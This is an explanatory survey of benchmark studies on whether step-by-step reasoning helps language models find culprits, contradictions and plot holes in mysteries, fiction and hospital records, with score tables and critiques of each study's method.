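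| Motive | jealous of Mack's promotion | Mack ridiculed her faith and pressed her to jump, which it forbids |
| Opportunity | admits he was at the site | left home in the same car as Mack and had signed up to jump |
| Suspicious trait | none | cleans the car obsessively |

Mackenzie says he was at the site, jumped and left, but the records list nobody there that day except Mack. Mackenzie's account is more credible than the records, because a suspect has little reason to falsely place himself at a murder scene, while records can easily be incomplete. Ana says she never went through with her jump, but she may still have been at the site. Both suspects therefore had a motive and a possible opportunity, but only Mackenzie had a weapon, so he is the benchmark's answer.

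Sprague and colleagues read a small sample of traces from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to see how they went wrong. The models often settled on a suspect early and then listed evidence against that suspect alone. Sometimes they convicted on a strong motive and ignored the other requirements. An invented trace with both faults might run:

> Mack mocked Ana's religion and pressed her to do something it forbids, which gave her a strong motive. They left home in the same car that morning, and the records show no one else at the site. She also cleans the car after every use, as if to remove traces. Ana is the most likely murderer.

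Everything before the verdict has some basis in the story. The model's error was failing to check whether Ana had access to a nunchaku. A longer trace with more about the quarrel over religion would be no better.

### The rule helped more than the reasoning

Sprague and colleagues tested several prompts on the 250 mysteries. The "rule" in the table tells the model that only the murderer has all three of means, motive and opportunity. Guessing would score 50%.

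| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Story and question only | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| Step by step | 56.0% | 65.6% |
| Step by step, with the rule | 61.6% | 80.4% |
| Step by step, with the rule and one solved example | 70.0% | 86.0% |

Human readers, who also had the rule, answered 92.1% correctly on average over 34 of the stories, and the majority vote of three readers was correct for 94.1%. Both models are now obsolete, so the gap between their scores and the human score is only of historical interest.

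Step-by-step prompting alone raised GPT-4's score by 0.8 points, or two stories out of 250, and lowered GPT-3.5's by eight stories. Adding the rule raised GPT-4's score by another 14.8 points. The first row may already include some unrequested reasoning, but the 14.8-point gain is between two prompts that both asked for reasoning.

The experiment did not include a prompt that stated the rule and asked for a direct answer, so the scores don't show whether reasoning helps a model follow a stated rule, one of the proposed mechanisms discussed earlier. GPT-4 might have gained as much from the rule without writing anything out, or it might have needed the written steps to apply it. The rule is also unusually good because the stories were generated from it, and few real case files come with such a rule.

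### Newer models on the same kind of story

Recent work on MuSR mostly offers individual cases, which show how newer models fail but not how often. *ABACUS* (2026) describes a case in which someone poisons a man called Murray with bleach. Both suspects have access to bleach. Gloria has a clear motive, because Murray leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. All the story mentions about Chris, a coach, is an old report that a player accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. A Kimi model chose Chris after interpreting that report as a possible blackmail motive, which the story does not support.

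*ABACUS* addresses this by having a model judge each suspect's means, opportunity and motive separately, as strong, partial or absent. A program then adds up the results (1, 0.5 or 0 for each, weighted by the model's probabilities). Gloria scored 2.37 and Chris 1.55, and most of the difference came from motive. This approach was right in every run, while a tuned direct prompt failed every time. However, the case was chosen to illustrate the method. When Sprague and colleagues tried a similar breakdown with GPT-4 on the full set, it scored 77.6%, slightly below the 80.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning with the rule.

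Extra searching can also repeat the same mistake. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) describes a MuSR story about a killing by crossbow in which tree of thoughts, the branching method mentioned earlier, produced several differently worded arguments for the same wrong suspect. They all rested on her skill with a crossbow and her presence at the scene, and agreement among arguments that share the same grounds is poor evidence that the answer is right.

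*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on a much wider range of tasks, including True Detective, a set of short mysteries that people wrote for a puzzle website. In one mystery, a salesman sees a customer return to his dressing room at 10:36 and finds him stabbed there at 11:10. Ed Puckett had left the fitting room by 10:25. Justin Tanner entered it at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04. GPT-5.6-Luna described Justin as "a likely suspect" in its trace but answered Ed.

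Salimi and colleagues treat this as a verdict disconnected from its reasoning. They may be right, but the trace may be a summary of hidden reasoning, which could have left out the step that led to Ed. It consists of short titled paragraphs about what the model is "trying" to do, as such summaries tend to.

I would also read one of their MuSR examples differently.

 

Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly chose Clara over Homer as the killer of a dancer. A second model graded the reasoning trace and marked the last step as unhelpful because it discusses only Homer. But in that step, Gemini notes that nothing places Homer at the scene. Under the rule for these stories, a missing opportunity clears him, so the step supports the verdict. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate the grading, and this example is a reason to treat automatic trace scores with caution.

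Step-by-step prompting raised the average score across the benchmark's datasets for four of the eight models, by up to 10.2 points, and the largest loss was 1.5 points. The differences were greater on inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, pooled across datasets. On these inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 27.5% of the time when it answered directly, 85.8% after three or four steps of reasoning, and 33.3% after eight. These results hint at a real gain on longer texts, but they don't show that models should stop at four steps. The direct score covers every item, whereas the short traces may come mostly from the easy ones.

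### Catching a witness in a false statement

In MuSR, the model chooses between two suspects, while *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) has many more possible answers. Its 306 questions come from *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*, Japanese detective games in which the player exposes false statements. The model receives character descriptions, a list of evidence and a list of statements, and has to name a statement and an item of evidence that contradict each other. In a simple case, a witness says that the defendant hit the victim twice, but the evidence records a single blow. Other contradictions take up to ten steps of inference to expose.

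The average question has 5.7 statements and 21.1 items of evidence, so there are more than a hundred possible pairs. The basic prompt averages 1,686 words and includes any passage from the story that the solution requires. A second version includes the whole case up to the question and averages 44,000 words.

Yuan and colleagues tested twelve models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Llama and Qwen families, all since superseded. DeepSeek-R1, which has built-in reasoning, did best, with 45.7% on the basic prompt. Among the five models without built-in reasoning, step-by-step prompting helped only the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The other four did about the same or slightly worse. In their traces, they often dwelt on one statement and one piece of evidence instead of searching through the other possible pairs, much as models committed early to one suspect in MuSR.

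However, the step-by-step prompt also included a worked example, which the basic prompt did not. Yuan and colleagues report that adding examples made results worse, so the example may have offset a modest gain from the reasoning.

The evidence on built-in reasoning is mixed. In every model, wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning traces than correct ones. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, since a hard question can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. QwQ-32B wrote far more than GPT-4.1 for about the same accuracy, but it beat every larger model except DeepSeek-R1. On one question, GPT-4.1 considered only one piece of evidence, wrote 111 tokens and got the answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,418 tokens, narrowed the evidence to three candidates and got it right. Longer reasoning seems to help when the model uses it to compare alternatives. None of these comparisons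 tests the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't show how much reasoning improves accuracy.

The full story raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by about 15% but lowered that of the Llama models. To check whether models had memorised the games, Yuan and colleagues removed all the descriptions, leaving only the names of the characters and evidence. Four models still averaged about 15% accuracy. In their traces, the models appeared to be guessing from the names, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that memory played little part. However, random guessing would score around 1%, so memory may have contributed.

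Memorization is a bigger worry with famous novels. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) asked models to name the culprit in published mysteries, and GPT-4o was right in 84% of them, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). But *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) points out that models may have seen the endings in training, and that a correct name doesn't show which clues led to it.

### What a guaranteed solution leaves out

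Many detective writers follow a convention called fair play. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) instructs an AI author to include everything needed to solve the case and arrange it so that a careful reader succeeds and a naive one is misled. *DetectiveQA* (2024) relies on the same convention, drawing its questions from novels of 100,000 to 250,000 words that give readers the same evidence as the detective.

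A guarantee that the killer is one of the listed suspects is a powerful clue. Suppose a police officer reading the Mack file thought it 60% likely that Mackenzie was the killer, 10% likely that Ana was, and 30% likely that someone else was. If the officer then learned that the killer had to be Mackenzie or Ana, the probability for Mackenzie would rise to 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or 86%, without any new evidence about him. The MuSR prompt includes this guarantee and requires the model to pick one option, so abstaining is never correct.

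In the courtroom games, the player also knows that a contradiction exists and that they must expose it to proceed. Yuan and colleagues made the puzzles stricter by removing loose contradictions and adding facts where the logic had gaps. The revised puzzles suit a test of deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) contrasts deduction with abduction, which means inferring the most plausible explanation, one that new information may overturn. The patient file calls for abduction, because the culture result might be wrong and a later test could change the answer.

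The Mackenzie story contains doubtful evidence, apparently by accident. The nunchaku among his belongings is covered in dust, which is odd for a weapon he bought a week earlier and supposedly used that day. A real investigator would want to know whether it was the murder weapon. But the dust is not in the tree of facts, so it doesn't affect the official answer, and a model that gave it serious weight could be marked wrong. The next section, on plot holes, covers unplanned contradictions of this kind.

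Habits that work on puzzles can also mislead elsewhere. For the department-store case, Salimi and colleagues used a prompt that includes the line "the obvious reading is usually wrong". That would be bad advice for reading a hospital record, where the obvious reading is usually right.

Puzzles also tend to supply all the evidence at once, whereas investigators have to decide what to look for and revise their theories as evidence comes in. In the interactive detective cases of *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025), models often asked about irrelevant periods and missed critical evidence. Salimi and colleagues tested whether models revise their theories by asking them to identify the group behind a cyberattack from evidence given in four to six instalments. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model never changed its answer. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one. Built-in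 reasoning was off or at its minimum throughout, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning would have led to more corrections.

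## Contradictions in fiction: plot holes and invented prequels

Someone reading a real file, unlike a player of the courtroom games, doesn't know whether it contains a contradiction, and a reader who looks for one can easily report one that isn't there. Two benchmarks built from fiction test models under this uncertainty. In one, a model decides whether a short story contradicts itself. In the other, it decides whether an invented episode from a character's past fits the novel the character comes from. In both, false alarms cause about as much trouble as missed contradictions.

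### How to plant a contradiction

A plot hole is a place where a story breaks its own logic. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) focus on continuity errors, which are statements that the rest of the story shows to be false. Spotting one often takes common sense as well as close reading. One of their examples is the film *Citizen Kane*, in which reporters try to explain Kane's dying words, although he died alone and nobody could have heard them.

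The FlawedFictions benchmark contains old stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, with errors planted in them. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts, lists the facts established in the first, and rates how much each one matters later. The method uses only moderately important facts, because reversing a trivial fact changes nothing and reversing a central one makes the story nonsensical. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false. Combining the original first act with the rewritten second and third acts produces a story that contradicts itself.

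One such story opens on a "late October afternoon", with refugees walking in the rain under trees of faded green and gold. Further on, they plod through morning mist under "blooming branches".

Some rewrites don't contradict the first act, so a model checked the changed lines five times, and a story was kept only if the model found an error at least four times. At least three paid readers then judged each remaining story, and about 70% passed. The benchmark has 414 stories averaging 731 words, half with a planted error and half in their original form. A second set of 200 fairy tales averages 2,703 words, and 97 of them contain a planted error. The paper's lead author checked about two-thirds of these longer tales alone, so their labels are probably a little less reliable.

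Each model gets two scores. Accuracy measures how often it correctly says whether a story contains an error. For stories that do contain one, the combined score also requires the model to quote at least one sentence that contains the error and at least one that the error contradicts. A model that always answers "no error" gets 50% on both scores.

Nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the shorter stories and reached 76% accuracy and a combined score of 68%. They rarely reported an error in a story that had none, but they missed more than a third of the planted errors, usually because they overlooked a detail.

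### What reasoning did to false alarms

None of the comparisons on these stories has the model answer without writing anything first. Even the basic prompt asks it to write an explanation and quote the suspect lines before it decides. The step-by-step prompt adds a scratchpad and two tips about what counts as an error. The experiment therefore measures the effect of reasoning beyond the explanation the basic prompt already requires.

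The table shows each model's scores before and after the change, in percent. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Ahuja and colleagues report.

| Stories | Model | Change | Accuracy | Combined score | Planted errors located | Sound stories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | built-in reasoning switched on | 66 → 73 | 55 → 66 | 67 → 72 | 56 → 41 |
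| Short | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | step-by-step prompt | 76 → 71 | 67 → 59 | 64 → 64 | 31 → 45 |
| Short | GPT-4o | step-by-step prompt | 60 → 64 | 51 → 58 | 34 → 33 | 31 → 18 |
| Short | o1 | low to high effort | 71 → 69 | 65 → 64 | 34 → 31 | 3 → 3 |
| Short | o3-mini | low to high effort | 55 → 63 | 52 → 47 | 12 → 25 | 7 → 31 |
| Long | GPT-4o | step-by-step prompt | 57 → 56 | 35 → 42 | 27 → 21 | 58 → 37 |
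| Long | o3-mini | low to high effort | 53 → 45 | 46 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 12 → 93 |

Built-in reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 7 points, with nearly all of the gain on stories without errors. The model reported far fewer errors in those stories when it reasoned, while it reported an error in almost the same share of flawed stories either way (88% and 87%). This is consistent with the reasoning trace letting the model check a suspected error and dismiss it. GPT-4o shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, reported errors more readily with the step-by-step prompt and lost 5 points of accuracy. Without that prompt, it had matched the human readers using about a tenth of the tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote with reasoning on.

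Extra reasoning effort made no real difference for o1. For o3-mini, it raised accuracy but lowered the combined score, and the other columns show why. At low effort, o3-mini reported few errors of any kind. At high effort, it located twice as many of the planted errors but wrongly flagged more than four times as many sound stories. It also reported errors in 57% of the flawed stories but located the planted error in only 25%, so many of the reports that counted as correct for accuracy pointed to the wrong lines.

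On the longer tales, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's combined score by 7 points while its accuracy stayed flat. The score rose because the model flagged errors in fewer of the sound stories. It located fewer of the planted errors than before, so the higher score does not reflect better localisation.

I am wary of the last row. At high effort, o3-mini appeared to report errors in about nine in ten of the longer stories, whether or not they had any, and its 45% accuracy is worse than guessing. But Ahuja and colleagues limited its output to 8,192 tokens, and it already averaged more than 5,000 on the short stories. A reply cut off before the verdict would contain neither quotations nor the phrase "No continuity error found". If the scorer counted every reply without that phrase as reporting an error, cut-off replies would produce this pattern. The low accuracy may be a real effect of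 overthinking, or it may be another case of the score depending on the format of the reply.

### Bluffs, broken plans and old news

Ahuja and colleagues report that reasoning models often fixed on a wrong hypothesis about where the plot hole was and kept building on it. Models did much the same with the murder mysteries, where they settled early on one suspect. Part of the problem is the number of sentence pairs that might contradict each other, which is 780 in a story of 40 sentences and 12,720 in one of 160. A model can't check them all, so it has to choose which suspicions to pursue, and a bad first choice wastes a lot of its reasoning.

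The paper also describes errors by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in detail. In one Norwegian tale, a traveller's white bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's cottage. A year later, a troll asks whether Halvor still has his big cat. Halvor says she is lying under the stove with seven kittens, all fiercer than she is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed that Halvor was bluffing and called this a continuity error because the bear belonged to the traveller.

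In another story, three men agree to meet at Holcomb's house and walk together to a haunted house. One of them, Palmer, never turns up, and his tracks in the snow lead straight from his lodgings to the haunted house. Claude objected that the tracks should have gone to Holcomb's first, as the men had planned. The story's explicit statement that Palmer did not keep the appointment supersedes the plan, but Claude kept treating the plan as a fact.

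A third error is confusing the date of a report with the date of the event. In a version of Sleeping Beauty, a countryman tells the prince that about fifty years ago he heard from his father, who had heard it from the grandfather, that a princess was asleep in the castle. Claude concluded that she had been asleep for only fifty years, although the spell was for a hundred. The same error in the patient file would mean treating the copied diagnosis of 19 May as a new finding.

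Both the Halvor story and the Palmer story contain a planted error, in lines that Claude did not mention. For example, the trolls look puzzled at finding no feast, although the family had laid the table for them. On the yes-or-no question, an answer therefore counts as correct even if it rests on misreading a bluff or a broken appointment.

A few of the apparent false alarms were real plot holes. When human readers checked the errors that models had reported in the unedited stories, they confirmed 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4 of 17 from o3-mini and 2 of 54 from GPT-4o-mini. Ahuja and colleagues left those stories out of the final scores. Otherwise, a model could be marked wrong for correctly identifying a contradiction that the story's author had introduced by accident.

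Summarising a story can also create a contradiction. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so its summary has a sleeping dragon chasing the prince. A reasoning trace that condenses a long file could lose a reconciling event in the same way, and the model might then reason correctly about a conflict that the file does not contain. *Lost in Stories* (2026) studies contradictions in long stories that models write themselves, using a language model to find and classify them. Error counts from such a checker depend heavily on how often it reports contradictions in stories that have none.

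### High scores with almost no reasoning

FlawedFictions looked much easier once researchers trained a model on it. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B a reward each time it answered the yes-or-no question correctly. Its accuracy on unseen stories rose from 57% to 89%, well above the human readers, while its average reply shrank from 400 tokens to 115. When they also penalised long replies, accuracy was 92% with 17 tokens. Another version, which could replace some written steps with internal vectors that never become words, scored 94% with six tokens. That leaves room for little more than the answer. (The test set has only about 62 stories, so the differences among the three trained versions come down to two or three stories.)

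These results might mean that a trained network can detect a contradiction in a short story without writing anything out, or only that it can recognise machine-written prose. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the later acts of every flawed story and none of the sound ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart without following the plot.

Ahuja and colleagues had considered a similar shortcut, but doubted that their models used it because those models reported plot holes in so many unedited stories. They also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two other sets of stories meant to have no plot holes. Both models did about as well when GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten these stories consistently from start to finish. They did much worse when the stories were flawed ones that GPT-4o had repaired by adding context, although nobody had confirmed that the repairs worked. A model trained on the benchmark could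 still use the shortcut, because training rewards any cue that works. Asking the trained model to quote the contradictory lines would help show whether it does, but Gurung and colleagues tested only the yes-or-no question.

### Does an invented past fit the novel?

A planted error in FlawedFictions contradicts something stated in the story, while the conflicts in *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) are usually less direct. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invented episodes from the earlier lives of 40 characters in 13 novels, among them *Rebecca* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Four annotators who knew the books well labelled each episode as consistent with the novel or contradicting it. The resulting dataset has 795 items, 361 of them contradictions. The annotators agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

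Some contradictions can be detected from a single sentence of the book. For example, an episode in which Eustace Scrubb of the Narnia stories is born in London contradicts the novel, which has him born in Cambridge. Most items are harder, and 88% require evidence from more than one part of the story. In another Narnia example, the Lady of the Green Kirtle sends Eustace to the Underland to rescue a prince and kill the serpent that enslaved him. To detect the contradiction, the reader has to know that the Lady is the serpent, and that Eustace found the Underland by accident after she had sent him somewhere else.

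The annotators followed rules that remove some of the ambiguity of real documents. They assumed that nothing happened between the invented episode and the start of the novel, because otherwise a reader could explain away any conflict. They also took whatever a character says as true unless it later turns out to be a lie. This second rule works for fiction, but it would mislabel the patient file, where nobody corrects the diagnosis in the last note.

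No model had a whole novel in its prompt. In the basic condition, the models saw the instructions, five worked examples and the invented episode, but no text from the novel, so they had to rely on what they had learned about it in training. Book text was also missing from a condition with many more examples and from one of the two conditions in which Yu and colleagues trained a model on the task. In the retrieval condition, a search program added the 40 passages that best matched the item, about 20,000 tokens in all. That is roughly a twentieth of a book, since the novels in one sample averaged 408,000 tokens.

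The worked examples in PRELUDE all put a short piece of reasoning before the answer, so there is no direct-answer condition against which to measure a gain from reasoning. PRELUDE is still useful for studying reasoning because the researchers also checked whether the stated reasons were sound.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Three new readers, who knew the books, labelled 100 of the items. Yu and colleagues checked the reasons the readers and some of the models gave.

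| Reader | Text supplied | Right answer | Right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | the book | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 65% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | retrieved passages | 66% | 47% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | web search | 63% | 51% |

The answer scores in the table are averages over three runs, except for Deep Research, while the scores for reasons come from each model's most accurate run, so the gaps between the two are approximate. Even so, more than a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers rested on a bad argument. Ranking the three systems by their reasons instead of their answers reverses the order, although with 100 items the differences are small.

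One of these lucky answers concerns *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a Chinese historical novel. In the invented episode, young Taishi Ci rescues an officer called Wu Anguo at Beihai, and Wu Anguo thanks him with a copy of a famous treatise on strategy. The episode doesn't fit because the novel portrays both men as fighters with no interest in strategy. The model also answered "contradict", but it reasoned that Wu Anguo appears only in a battle at Hulao Pass and so could not have served at Beihai. In the novel, he fights at the pass as a member of Beihai's forces, so the passage the model cited supports the claim that he served there.

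With only two labels, a model that reasons badly still has a fair chance of choosing the right one, so scoring only the labels will overestimate how well it understands its documents. The stated reason may also be unfaithful, since the model may have correctly but vaguely detected that the episode was out of character, then generated an objection that played no part in its choice of label.

### More text, more objections

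Supplying passages from the novel had mixed effects, even though the models otherwise had only their memory to rely on. The next table gives the F1 score for each label on all 795 items, without and with the retrieved passages.

| Model | F1 on "consistent" | F1 on "contradict" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 → 61 | 46 → 65 | 58 → 63 |
| o3-mini | 69 → 67 | 38 → 53 | 54 → 60 |
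| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 → 51 | 53 → 67 | 61 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 → 49 | 61 → 67 | 62 → 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 → 54 | 69 → 68 | 65 → 61 |

Most models tended to answer "consistent" when they were not given the book, presumably because they could not recall enough of the plot to find a contradiction. When given passages from it, several tended to answer "contradict", and Yu and colleagues found that they often relied on minor or debatable inconsistencies.

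In one invented prequel, a dying mother tells her son, Murong Bo, that their clan can never live alongside the ruling dynasty. This is consistent with the novel, where a flashback shows her training him harshly to restore the family's throne. One model answered correctly from memory but switched to the wrong answer when given passages from the novel. Its explanation was that the clan's ambition passed from father to son and that the mother's role had "no textual basis". The passages included the flashback, but the model did not identify it as a scene from Murong Bo's childhood.

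This mistake and the one about Wu Anguo both come from treating an omission as a contradiction. A novel that never mentions a conversation does not rule it out, and a twentieth of a novel rules out even less. A model could make the same error with a patient's case file, taking a symptom's absence from the notes as evidence that the patient never had it.

DeepSeek-R1 and the Gemini models did worse overall, while GPT-4o and o3-mini did better. Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely on their existing knowledge and neglect the text in the prompt. I find this only partly convincing, because the shift towards "contradict" shows that DeepSeek-R1 was responding to the passages, though poorly. The order of the passages may matter less than one would expect in a narrative. Sorting them into the order of the book, instead of putting the best matches first, lowered GPT-4o's average from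 63 to 60.

Training did not help either. With retrieved passages, Qwen3-32B was right 61% of the time before training on nearly 700 labelled examples and 60% after. A much smaller model had gained more than 30 points on FlawedFictions from fewer than 300 examples. The training methods differed, so the comparison is loose, but it adds to the suspicion that the flawed stories in FlawedFictions contain a cue that is easier to learn than how to read for contradictions.

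### How much does length matter?

In FlawedFictions, accuracy fell from 76% on the short stories to 56% on the long ones for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 70% to 61% for o1 at medium effort. But the longer set consists entirely of fairy tales and was checked less thoroughly, so length is not the only difference. Within the shorter set, a story's length correlated only weakly with a model's combined score, mostly between −0.1 and −0.2, although the correlation was statistically significant for 13 of 14 models.

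Later models handle long texts better. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), most models still scored lower on longer documents, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on samples of 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on samples of 256,000. The paper concludes that the difficulty for the best models now lies in connecting distant parts of a text and handling complex logic.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, separate the effect of length from the amount of searching. Their inputs are lists of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and the central task is to find the one place where five consecutive words are in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort and with plenty of room to write, succeeded 92% of the time on lists of about 26,000 words. With shorter words, so that 60,000 fit in the same number of tokens, it succeeded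 10% of the time. The number of places to check mattered far more than the number of tokens. For contradictions, the number of possible pairs of statements grows even faster than the text, which may be why a model that easily finds a single fact in a novel can miss a contradiction in a story of a few thousand words.

### Switching reasoning on with newer models

The models tested on the stories and prequels are now well out of date. Jain and Velingker tested newer ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to "none" and to "high". The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each setting, with output limited to about 16,000 tokens.

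| Task | Opus 4.6, none → high | GPT-5.4, none → high |
|---|---|---|
| Find five words that each match a given letter pattern | 53 → 87 | 96 → 95 |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 25 → 97 | 2 → 62 |
| The same, in the words of a real document | 10 → 61 | 1 → 36 |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 5 → 23 | 0 → 12 |
| Find five words in order among scattered near misses | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
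| The same near misses, grouped around the answer | 30 → 98 | 5 → 70 |

GPT-5.4 needed no reasoning to match letter patterns, a task in which it can judge each word separately. All of Opus 4.6's failures on that task were refusals to answer, so its apparent gain is little evidence that reasoning helped. When the task required comparing each word with its neighbour, reasoning greatly improved both models' results. The true gain may be even larger, because the prompt asked for the final answer at the end of the response, so a model could write out some working first even with reasoning set to "none".

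The longest-run task is closer to confirming that a story has no contradictions, because both require checking the whole text. A model can stop searching once it has found one run of five words, but it has to check the whole list to identify the longest run. Reasoning helped on this task too, but both models were still wrong most of the time.

The near misses are alphabetical runs with two words swapped. Eight of them scattered through a random list eliminated the gain from reasoning, while the same eight grouped around the answer did no harm. Scattered near misses did much less damage in real documents, where Opus 4.6 at high effort still found the answer 49% of the time. Ordinary prose seems to provide landmarks that random strings lack. But even in real documents, the models were searching for alphabetical order and could ignore what the text meant, so these results are better evidence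 about searching than about understanding a narrative.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests contradiction detection more directly, in artificial chains of logical statements. Seven open models without built-in reasoning scored zero or almost zero. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, has built-in reasoning and was right 75% of the time when the contradiction came early and 70% when it came late. The models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Scores of exactly zero suggest that some of the models never reported a contradiction.

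Most failures on the word lists happened because the model ran out of tokens. A higher token limit helped GPT-5.4 on most tasks, but barely helped on the scattered near misses. Jain and Velingker also reran Opus 4.6 with four times as many tokens on five lists where it had run out. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer. The open models' traces are fully visible, and in some of them the model reached the right part of the list, expressed uncertainty about it, and repeated the same line until it ran out of tokens.

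## Hospital records: 95 models on 87 tasks

The largest comparison of direct and step-by-step answers on real documents is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on hospital records, case reports and online consultations. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the models. But the eight models tested with built-in reasoning both on and off all scored higher with it on when prompted for only an answer. These results can both be true because prompting and training produce different kinds of reasoning, and because the average score measures more than judgement.

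### Two instructions for the same record

The tasks come from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that puts 59 existing datasets in nine languages into a common format. In some tasks the model labels a record, for example with a diagnosis or a prediction of whether the patient will die in hospital. In others it lists drugs and doses, finds names that a hospital must remove for privacy, assigns billing codes or writes a summary. The records were not chosen for conflicting evidence, so the study is better evidence about real clinical text than about contradictory text.

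Both prompts specified the same fixed answer format. The direct prompt also included "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION", while the step-by-step prompt included "PROVIDE DETAILED ANALYSIS BEFORE THE RESULT". In the first section's terms, these direct answers were requested rather than forced, so some models may have reasoned anyway.

For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the score is accuracy. For extraction tasks, it is an F1 score that counts an item only if the model gets all its details right, such as a drug's dose. For summaries and free-text answers, it is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases the model's text shares with a reference text. A model's overall score, out of 100, is the plain average over the 87 tasks.

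With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o's overall score fell from 44.2 to 40.7. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, lost the most, falling 9.6 points from an already low 20.4. Thirteen models gained, but ten gained less than a point and none gained more than 2.2.

Wu and colleagues report that weaker models lost more. This is true of relative losses, which averaged 5.8% of the score for the strongest fifth of the models and 9.9% for the weakest fifth. In points, the paper's table shows a slightly larger loss for the strongest fifth (2.4) than for the weakest (1.9). The weakest models lost a larger share because their scores were lower to begin with. The figures therefore only weakly support the paper's suggestion that reliable reasoning takes a more capable model.

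The result held across different wordings. Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts and tested them on four large open models. Including the original pair, the direct prompt scored higher in all 20 comparisons, by between 1.2 and 3.4 points. But the reasoning prompts were all general, such as asking the model to work through the task "like a clinical expert". None included instructions to date each finding, trace a diagnosis to its source or apply a stated labelling rule. In the murder mysteries, adding the rule raised GPT-4's score far more than asking for reasoning did. However, *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) found that structured prompts sometimes made models worse at clinical decisions, particularly when the prompts imposed elaborate steps.

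### Looking for the cause in the traces

Wu and colleagues examined the traces in four ways. They found correlations in the first three analyses and counted errors in the fourth, so none shows what caused the losses.

The researchers first examined how scores varied with the length of a model's trace. For four models, they sorted each task's items by trace length, split them into ten equal groups, and compared step-by-step and direct scores within each group. GPT-4o's step-by-step score was roughly 5% below its direct score in the group with the shortest traces and 15% below in the group with the longest. For Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, the gap grew from about 5% to 22%.

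Comparing both answers on the same items largely controls for the difficulty of the documents. But some documents may both lead to longer traces and give reasoning more chances to go wrong. To separate the effect of trace length from that of the document, an experiment would have to vary trace length on the same documents. The pattern is reversed across recent large reasoning models, where *BRIDGE* found that those that wrote more did better at classifying English texts. Better models may usually write longer traces, even if an unusually long trace from any one model may indicate that its reasoning has gone wrong.

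The second analysis measured how much of the record each trace covered. A program called cTAKES picked out the medical concepts in the record and in the trace, and coverage is the share of the record's concepts that also appear in the trace:

coverage = (concepts in both the record and the trace) ÷ (concepts in the record).

Suppose the program finds six concepts in the patient file: cough, weight loss, chest X-ray, tuberculosis, sputum culture and knee pain. A trace that mentions only the X-ray, tuberculosis and the knee has a coverage of 3/6, or 50%. Across the models in this analysis, the loss from step-by-step prompting shrank as coverage rose. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where a trace that left out the negative culture could not reach the right answer by sound reasoning. However, direct scores also rose with coverage, so some of the pattern probably comes from records that were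 easier to begin with. Coverage also doesn't measure what the trace says about a concept, so a trace could mention all six, repeat the copied diagnosis as correct, and still score 100%.

For the third analysis, Wu and colleagues compared the words in traces that led to right and wrong answers, leaving out any word that also appeared in the record. Traces that led to wrong answers had more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, while those that led to right answers had more names of diseases and treatments. The comparison covers only the step-by-step answers, so it can't show whether the models had the same trouble with numbers when answering directly. Tasks with many laboratory results may also be harder whichever way the model answers.

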